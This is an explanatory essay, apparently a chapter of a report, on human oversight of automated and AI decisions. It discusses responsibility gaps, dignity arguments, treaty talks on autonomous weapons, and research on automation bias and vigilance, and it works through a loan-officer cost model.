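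English courts have been able to enforce such sums since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, unless they are out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would treat the upkeep of human backup as a legitimate interest, but only where the promise is large enough to separate good sellers from bad ones. How large it is in practice depends on what the market expects courts to enforce. Courts therefore respond to expectations about what courts will do:

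*m*<sub>next</sub> = 1 + λ*F*(*m*)

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is large enough, and λ is the extra multiple courts allow when they recognise the interest. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, which gives a tipping point of 1.77. If the market expects courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, the multiple rises to 4. If it expects less, the multiple falls to 1, which is ordinary compensation. At that level no promise works unless the buyer can prove every failure.

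A temporary loss of insurance can push the market past the tipping point. In January 2026 some insurers began to exclude generative AI. In one of Bauer's simulations, the available insurance limits what sellers can pay to 1.5 times the value at stake. The expected multiple drops below 1.77 by the third period and stays low after the cover returns, but it recovers if the exclusion lasts only one period.

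These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. He chose the model's values from legal sources and his earlier work instead of estimating them from contracts. Companies could also avoid the problem by making the payment a main term of the contract rather than a penalty for breach.

The simplest result, which depends on fewer assumptions, is that if failures are hard to prove, paying only for proven losses costs a seller too little to make it keep good analysts. Punitive damages can correct this when someone sues over an injury, as in *Benavides*, but Bauer classes American contract law as allowing only compensation.

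### Someone who can be questioned

An overseer who cannot catch most errors may still be useful as a witness after one gets through. She can say how long she had to decide, what the screen showed and what happened to colleagues who rejected the score. Logs would record some of this, but probably not that her manager had told her to stop slowing down the queue. If the bank automates the decision completely, an investigator has no overseer to interview.

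A human in the loop can even strengthen the case against the maker. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that Benavides's family argues the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. The driver's beliefs about the car were part of the case against Tesla, as well as an explanation of his own mistake.

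This reply justifies keeping a person who can explain what happened, but not making that person take the blame. The loan officer will speak less freely if she could lose her job for an honest answer. A law could require the bank to make her available to investigators, protect her from dismissal for what she tells them, and leave the compensation to the bank and its vendor. The law would still need an exception for someone like the lawyer in *Noland*, who had every chance to check and did not.

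## The case for keeping some judgements with people

Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners want regulators to begin by listing the decisions that nobody may hand over to a machine, however accurate it is. The usual example is killing in war. Sentencing people to prison and removing children from their parents are plausible additions. Better supervision would not satisfy them, and neither would having a person testify after something has gone wrong, because their main objection is not that machines make mistakes.

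### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was concerned with machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for it if it does not work as specified, and the operator answers for how they use it. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so neither of them can fully predict what it will do. In steps, the argument is:

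1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can foresee and control everything that a learning machine does.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm it causes.

This argument does not show that any decision must be left to people. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, and expected society to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close. Anyone arguing for a ban must also assume that some acts are permissible only if somebody can justly be held responsible for them.

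In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends that premise for killing in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, and a machine that chooses for itself will do things they did not choose. The commander who sent it out did not pick the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

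The second premise is weak for the bank's credit score, because testing could reveal many of its errors. Failing to test it would be careless, and carelessness is an ordinary ground for blame. The premise is stronger for a weapon that adapts in the field, but a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians is still reckless. Sparrow's argument works best for a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon and was unlucky.

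Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the first premise. He thinks holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices that can extend to new technologies. If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant, for example, she can demand an explanation, and the bank can apologise and correct the score, even if nobody foresaw the error. This seems right for a loan, but it is less satisfying for the bombed soldiers, because an explanation and a software update do not adequately replace a trial.

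Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject Sparrow's premise that there must be someone to blame for each death. In their view, the important question is whether a weapon distributes the risk of death fairly. They think some autonomous weapons could pass that test, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are always bad. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* is about choices in which every option does some wrong, such as giving the only ventilator to one of two patients. A doctor can pretend that the choice was easy, make it and live with the guilt, or leave it to someone else, who then carries the burden. If a machine chooses, nobody has to carry it. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worth having. The danger is that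 whoever sets the machine's priorities still makes a choice about who gets ventilators, and may welcome a gap that hides it.

Danaher and Sparrow disagree most sharply about grave decisions. Sparrow thinks somebody must be responsible for killing because it is so grave, while on Danaher's argument the weight of a tragic choice is a reason to spare people from making it. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle this, because they disagree about what responsibility is for.

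### What a machine cannot give the person it judges

The argument from dignity concerns the person on the receiving end. Heyns (2013), then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council that most legal and moral codes assume that humans will make decisions to take life. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. A general version of the argument is:

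1. Some decisions respect a person only if whoever makes them can understand what is at stake for that person and answer to them.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. Therefore, a machine that makes such a decision wrongs the person, even if the decision is correct.

Suppose software and a judge would both give a man ten years in prison. The judge knows what ten years of a life means. The man can speak to her, she might change her mind, and she has to give him her reasons. On the dignity view, he loses something important if the software sentences him, even though he serves the same ten years. The argument is weaker when software refuses someone a loan, because the harm is less grave and another bank may lend the money.

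Many human decisions also fail the standard in the first premise. A gunner who shells a distant building knows nothing about the people inside, and a loan officer with seven minutes may not consider what a refusal means to the applicant. Supporters can accept that such decisions fall short, but then they must also require the person deciding to think about the case, rather than just sign off on it.

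Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects the first premise as a general rule for decisions by the state. He considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- humans might be more accurate across the whole population
- people have an interest in taking part in the decision and hearing reasons
- machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual
- machine decisions might harm society more widely

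Huq finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, because machines are sometimes more accurate, human reasoning can be opaque too, and officials also judge individuals by generalisations. He would instead give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. He thinks this would usually deal better with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

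A score is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. If the bank gives 100 applicants a 60 per cent chance of repaying and 60 of them repay, the score is well calibrated for that group. It may still be badly wrong about one of them, such as a woman just back from parental leave who is almost certain to repay. A right to a well-calibrated score would not help her unless she could also challenge how the bank had applied it to her. Huq could reply, as Green does, that the bank should add the missing fact to the score.

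His argument allows for reserving a short list of decisions for people. He bases the limits of machine decisions on what predictive tools can technically do, and some official decisions are not predictions. Software can estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and later records can show whether the estimate was right, but they can't show how much mercy the defendant deserved.

### Meaningful human control

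*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), aims to prevent responsibility gaps through design. It gives a philosophical account of "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons had made popular. One coalition of these campaigners, Stop Killer Robots, told states in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility and accountability are possible only with such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of free will in which people control what they do if their conduct responds to reasons and is their own. They turn this into two conditions for meaningful human control over a system that includes people and machines.

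The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose the bank wants to lend fairly to people who will repay. A score that marks down a parent returning from leave because their income fell, without accounting for why it fell, fails to track the bank's reasons. The loan officer could correct this by reading the file. If she signs without reading it, she and the score together still fail to track those reasons.

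The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. The loan officer knows that her name is on the letter but not why the score was 41, so she meets only part of the condition. The vendor's engineer may understand the score but not see himself as answerable to applicants. The head of credit could meet the whole condition if he had the score tested, understood the results and accepted responsibility for using it.

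The bank could therefore have meaningful human control with nobody in the loop. If the vendor added parental leave to the score and the head of credit understood the score's limits, the bank might satisfy both conditions while issuing refusals automatically. The theory explains why the officer's signature provides so little control, but it does not support reserving decisions for people, because it could allow any decision to be handed to a system that tracked the right reasons and that someone understood.

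The theory is also difficult to enforce. A bank's moral reasons may conflict with its applicants', and the theory does not specify how closely a system must track either set of reasons.

### Turning the view into a rule on weapons

States have spent more than ten years discussing such rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The parties did agree to ban blinding lasers in 1995. On landmines, frustrated countries left the UN process and wrote their own treaty, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

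A group of government experts met for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to write elements of a possible agreement. Its chair presented the result in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The draft would have states ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as these:

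- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- the people using the weapon limit its types of target, area, duration and number of attacks
- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention
- someone can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself

States should also train operators and reduce automation bias as far as possible. These are mostly rules for supervising a weapon that selects its own targets, and the draft does not reserve the decision to kill for a person. In Baum and Laux's terms, many of the rules are limits set in advance.

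In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would let states use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning and an unlawful one by the afternoon, and a machine could miss the change.

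The reasons in the ICRC's paper are mainly about error and misuse. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could avoid attacking people who are wounded or surrendering, and fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. These are good reasons for a ban now, but the first would weaken if machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, and only a reason like dignity supports a ban however accurate the weapons are.

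The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the report affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and other states had weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Of these, the reference to ethics matters most to the dignity argument, because without it a state that believes its weapon complies with the law of war has less reason to keep a person in the decision.

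Some states already read the requirement narrowly. Turkey said, in a statement recorded in a UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes, and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions.

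The parties disagreed about the next step before their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador suggested a draft by 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed taking five years to write non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called on states "to negotiate an instrument", in the ICRC's words.

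The conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, but the ICRC (2026) regretted that it gave no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

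The 2021 review conference also sent the subject back to experts, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. The talks have moved forward since then, because the experts now have an agreed set of elements and an instrument to write. But the states that opposed binding rules can still block such rules in 2028.

The diplomats also disagree about the responsibility gap. The experts' chair said that some states want new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps, while Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient (Al-Monitor, 2026). The 2025 draft states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not give any particular commander the foresight and control that Matthias thought responsibility required. A court that relied on the declaration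 alone could make an officer a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure the officer had little control over.

### What a list of reserved decisions would need

A law based on this view would need criteria for which decisions to reserve for people. Based on the arguments for this view, the criteria could be how serious and reversible the decision is, whether it condemns the person, and whether it involves more than prediction. A prison sentence would probably qualify on all three, and an ordinary loan decision on none. Article 22 of the GDPR is much broader and can cover an ordinary loan.

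The list would give a separate field of regulation a clear subject and one strict duty, to leave the listed decisions to people. It would not need a new regulator, because criminal procedure could reserve sentencing for judges and a weapons treaty could reserve killing for soldiers. The list would also do little about the many handovers to AI that stayed lawful, including the bank's.

The greatest weakness of this case is that a person can approve a decision without exercising much judgement. The 2025 weapons draft covers systems that can attack without an operator intervening, so it would probably not cover a weapon that proposes a target and must wait for approval. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) reported that Israeli intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed in Gaza by a system called Lavender, mostly to check that the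 target was a man. His sources were anonymous, and the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the account is accurate, people exercised hardly any judgement even though a person authorised every strike.

A reserved list therefore has to protect the judgement as well as the final approval. The strictest rule would keep the machine's recommendation out of the decision. A looser one would make a judge write down her view and her reasons before she saw any score. Both would sacrifice some accuracy if the machine predicts better than the judge. If judges decided without a tool that was better at identifying dangerous defendants, they would jail some people who could safely have gone home. Supporters of reserved decisions need to explain why keeping the judgement with a human justifies jailing those people.

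## How people fail at supervising automation

Lawmakers usually require a human overseer so that she will catch the system's errors, whereas someone who wants judges to pass sentence for reasons of dignity can accept that a machine might predict better. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people catch such errors since the Second World War. Their classic experiments used dials, simulated cockpits and cluttered images rather than AI, but the tasks were similar to the loan officer's. She has to notice when a system that is nearly always right goes wrong, while also doing other work.

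### Looking for errors that seldom occur

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and to respond whenever it jumped two steps at once. In a two-hour session, they began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

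In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about the operators of automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from such research that nobody can do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults. Her conclusion is stronger than Mackworth's results, since his participants still noticed most of the jumps, but her advice to have an automatic alarm do the watching is sound. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm itself has failed, and an operator is unlikely to do that well if it has worked for years. Bainbridge also points out that keeping a log does not keep operators alert, because they can write down the readings without taking them in. A bank that made its officer type a reason for every decision might have the same problem.

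People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they are searching actively. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images of overlapping, half-transparent objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. If the bank's system gets 2 per cent of its recommendations wrong, the officer's sixty daily files contain about one wrong recommendation.

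Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists look for the same breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a test where it was common. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the test. A bank that tested its officer on files full of planted errors could therefore overestimate how well the officer catches errors in ordinary work. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained luggage screeners missed rare targets too.

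In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items. This let them study targets much rarer than a laboratory experiment can manage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An officer might similarly learn to spot the system's most common mistake but keep missing a rare one, such as a score that is wrong only for parents returning from leave.

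Some of these misses may happen because people press the button too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that people who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and sometimes do so just as they see the target. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. But haste cannot explain every miss. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for a common target and a rare one at the same time. They missed the rare one more often and found it more slowly, although tiredness or haste should have affected both.

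### Relying on a system that is usually right

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Their participants steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges at the same time on a flight simulator. Automation was supposed to correct faults on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it did not. For some participants the automation's reliability stayed constant, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant.

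When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the failures, but when they had three tasks, they gave their attention to the two that needed it. Using a credit score resembles the constant condition, because the officer sees the software perform the same way every day. She also has less chance than the participants had to learn that the automation can fail. One in fifty of the bank's recommendations is wrong, while even the more reliable automation in the experiment missed about one fault in eight.

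Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contradictory information.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and whether they follow its instructions when these are wrong. Eighty students completed simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the other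 instruments were always right.

According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

They did this even though they underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of events, but on average they thought it announced about 81 per cent. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors. The loan officer could likewise know the system's error rate and still feel that checking the score was somebody else's job.

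Even so, students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses to the unaided students' 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because the unaided students had no wrong instructions to follow. The aid was therefore worth having unless an error it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error it prevented, which could easily happen in a cockpit or a hospital.

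*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) brings together research on complacency and automation bias, treating them as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part. Someone who has learned that a system is usually right spends less time on the information that would reveal an error. She then misses problems the system doesn't flag and follows its advice when it is wrong.

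Inattention may not explain every commission error. Skitka points out that people might also notice the contrary evidence and discount it because it did not come from the computer. Giving the bank's officers extra time would help one who never opened the file, but would do little for one who read it and still gave the score more weight.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance". They think the word misleads people about the causes, and so encourages employers to respond with training or new procedures that address only some of those causes. An officer who spends most of her day on files the system marks as doubtful may be using her time sensibly, even though she will miss errors in the rest. If so, her employer should examine her workload before blaming her attitude.

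### Whether experience, training or accountability protects people

Parasuraman and Manzey find complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. They report that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which also affects teams.

Training can reduce how often people obey an automated aid's wrong directives. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task with the aid, some alone and some in pairs. Students given ordinary instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives, compared with 2.59 for those who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand. The training had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed. Other measures made no significant difference to either kind of error: telling students that they must check every directive, displaying the word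 "Verify" beside each one, and adding a second person to help watch.

These results give some support to the EU AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias. Awareness helped students resist wrong advice, although the trained students still obeyed more than two in five of the wrong directives, and it did not help them notice problems that the system failed to mention. The results are less encouraging for rules that rely on a second person to check, but Skitka's pairs watched one screen together, and the second student also had arithmetic to do. The Act's two-person rule for biometric identification requires each person to check the match separately.

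Making people answer for the result may not make them check automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be the kind of people who feel accountable. The experiment therefore gives a bank little reason to think that printing the officer's name on every letter will make her check the files.

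The pilots were also likely to remember warning signs they had expected but that had not appeared. This weakens the case for keeping an overseer as a witness. For example, a loan officer could sincerely tell an investigator that she had seen a payslip supporting the score when there was none in the file, so the investigator would need the logs as well as her account.

### Taking over without practice

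Bainbridge wrote mainly about how automation changes the work left to people. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that were too hard to automate. Those tasks may have little to do with each other, and the designer may not have thought much about how anyone would do them.

Taking over from the machine is usually one of these tasks. Physical skills decline without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently if they seldom need it. An operator who has spent years monitoring a plant may therefore control it like a beginner. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, when the job calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day worked partly because their operators had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that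 experience. The bank could have the same problem once the officers who learned from files retire.

An operator also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge describes people coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to intervene has only minimal information.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this loss of awareness, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. People chose routes in a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that uses rules to recommend decisions. Some had more control over the choice than others. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who understood the situation less well took longer. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris think the loss most likely happened because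 people were passively receiving decisions instead of working them out.

Which part of a task is automated may matter more than how much of it is. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people perform a simulated control task with different parts automated. People recovered worse from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, but they had higher situation awareness when it selected among the options. These findings are hard to apply to lending, where selecting is most of the work and carrying out the decision means little more than sending a letter.

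Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to check a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. Green made the same criticism of government algorithms almost forty years later. Checking the computer is impossible only if the operator has to repeat its reasoning. A loan officer cannot recalculate a score built from hundreds of variables, but she can see that the income on a payslip differs from the income on the form.

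Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

### Rejecting advice that is right

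People can also use automation too little. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) calls this disuse, and calls overreliance misuse. Disuse commonly begins with false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is, which can produce an alarm that is nearly always wrong when it sounds.

Suppose 50 of every 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent, and a bank installs an alarm that detects 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest applications. It will flag 45 frauds and about 498 honest applications, so only about one alert in twelve is genuine. An officer who has investigated dozens of honest applicants will probably start dismissing alerts, including some that are correct. If so, the bank will catch fewer than 90 per cent of frauds, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise that rate for the alarm.

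Some people reject automation because they do not want to depend on it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on their skills and to the unpleasantness of a boring job with a lot of responsibility. Switching to manual at least kept the operators in practice. She also cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work.

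Misuse and disuse can occur in the same person. If an employer tried to reduce the loan officer's complacency by urging her to disagree with the scores more often, she could therefore overturn more correct scores as well as more wrong ones.

### When checking adds more errors than it removes

Whether an overseer improves decisions therefore depends on both how many wrong recommendations she catches and how many correct ones she rejects. Suppose the bank's system makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 2 per cent of them, or 200, wrong. The officer catches 30 per cent of the errors, close to the 33 per cent that people caught in the constant condition of the gauge experiment, and so corrects 60. She also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct recommendations, which is 294.

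She missed 140 errors and introduced 294, leaving the bank with 434. It would have had 200 if it had sent out the system's recommendations unread. Yet she left 97 per cent of the correct recommendations alone, and a manager who read only the 60 cases she corrected would think her valuable.

Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally bad. To allow for their costs, let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error and *W* the cost of a wrong override. Oversight reduces the total cost of errors only if

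*e* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W*

The left side is the cost she saves per recommendation, and the right side is the cost she adds. With the bank's figures, these are 0.006*M* and 0.0294*W*, so she reduces the total cost only if a missed error costs more than 4.9 times as much as a wrong override.

The same officer does help if a wrong override costs only a tenth as much as a missed error, say €100 rather than €1,000. The system alone would cost the bank €200,000 in errors. With the officer, 140 missed errors would cost €140,000 and 294 wrong overrides €29,400, a total of €169,400. That saves €30,600, but she would need about 167 working days to review 10,000 files at sixty a day, so her pay might use up most of the saving.

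A more accurate system makes the condition harder to meet, because the officer has fewer errors to catch and more chances to override a correct recommendation. In the table, the officer's performance stays the same and only the system's error rate changes.

| System's error rate | Errors without the officer | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors with the officer | For her to help, a missed error must cost more than |
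|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 270 | 970 | 0.9 times a wrong override |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 294 | 434 | 4.9 times a wrong override |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15 | 299 | 334 | 19.9 times a wrong override |

So a bank could start with a poor system and an officer who slightly improves on its recommendations, then upgrade the system and, out of habit, keep the officer. The final decisions would be better than before, but worse than the new system's recommendations alone.

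A real officer's performance would probably change with the system's error rate. Wolfe and colleagues' research suggests that she would catch a smaller share of errors as they became rarer, which would make the condition even harder to meet. But people who rarely expect an error also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so *f* would probably fall too, and the table may exaggerate the damage at the lowest error rate. It is hard to improve one of these rates without worsening the other. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and the only one that worked, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms.

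To find out whether the officer does more good than harm, the bank needs only the share of her overrides that are right and the relative cost of the two kinds of error, not all three rates. If both kinds of error cost the same, she helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, 60 of her 354 overrides are right, or 17 per cent, which is too few. If a wrong override costs a tenth as much as a missed error, she needs to be right only about one time in eleven, or 9 per cent, so 17 per cent is enough. The bank could estimate her share from a sample of her overrides, but it would be hard to judge those in which she refused a loan, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

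The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. A bank that refuses a reliable borrower may lose only some interest, but the borrower may lose a home. Suppose the officer reviews only refusals. The bank might lose money on the loans she wrongly grants and conclude that it should remove her, while a regulator that counted the applicants' losses could conclude from the same figures that she should stay.

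An overseer may also be worth keeping in case the system suddenly gets worse. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 20 per cent, an officer with the same habits would correct 600 errors in 10,000 recommendations and add 240, a net improvement even if all errors were equally serious. She could do much more good by noticing the change and stopping the system. But she would have to notice it after months of steady performance, when the gauge experiment suggests she would be least attentive.

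## What experiments with AI advice show

The classic experiments on automation did not use modern AI, but since about 2020 researchers have studied people who get advice from AI systems on whom to hire, what is wrong with a patient or which families to investigate. Some of these studies compare people who have the advice with people who do not, and others compare people who have it with the AI system working alone. The choice of comparison matters for oversight, because a loan officer could make better decisions with an AI system's score than without it, but worse decisions than the system would make alone.

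*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to improve on the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models existed, so the averages are most useful as a prediction to check against later work.

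### Whether people correct a biased system

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to.

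The applicants were real people who had earlier completed two tasks. The hiring task was to add up numbers for five minutes. In the lending task, they received borrowed money, saw it triple, and decided how much to send back. The researchers trained AI models to predict how each applicant had done. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" model also used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. About a third of the professionals received advice from the fair model, a third from the generic model, and a third received none. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

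The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above another, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Despite the warning, they were no less likely to follow the discriminatory model than the fair one.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals favoured. They favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

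The professionals also applied their own prejudices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians Italian ones, and people who said they preferred a group chose it more often, even when the fair model ignored that trait. Personal preferences had about the same influence whether people used the fair model, the generic one or no model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit themselves, but their figures support the milder reading that the professionals seem to have brought the same prejudices to every version of the task, and that the fair model offset only some of them.

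Money may explain why the professionals did not resist the discriminatory model more. The researchers paid each of them according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed, with no payment for being fair, and most would have earned more by following either model every time. A bank creates a similar incentive when it rewards its officers for loans that are repaid. In follow-up interviews, thirteen of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

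EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The Commission's researchers are therefore questioning an assumption behind the Commission's own AI Act, which expects overseers to help protect fundamental rights.

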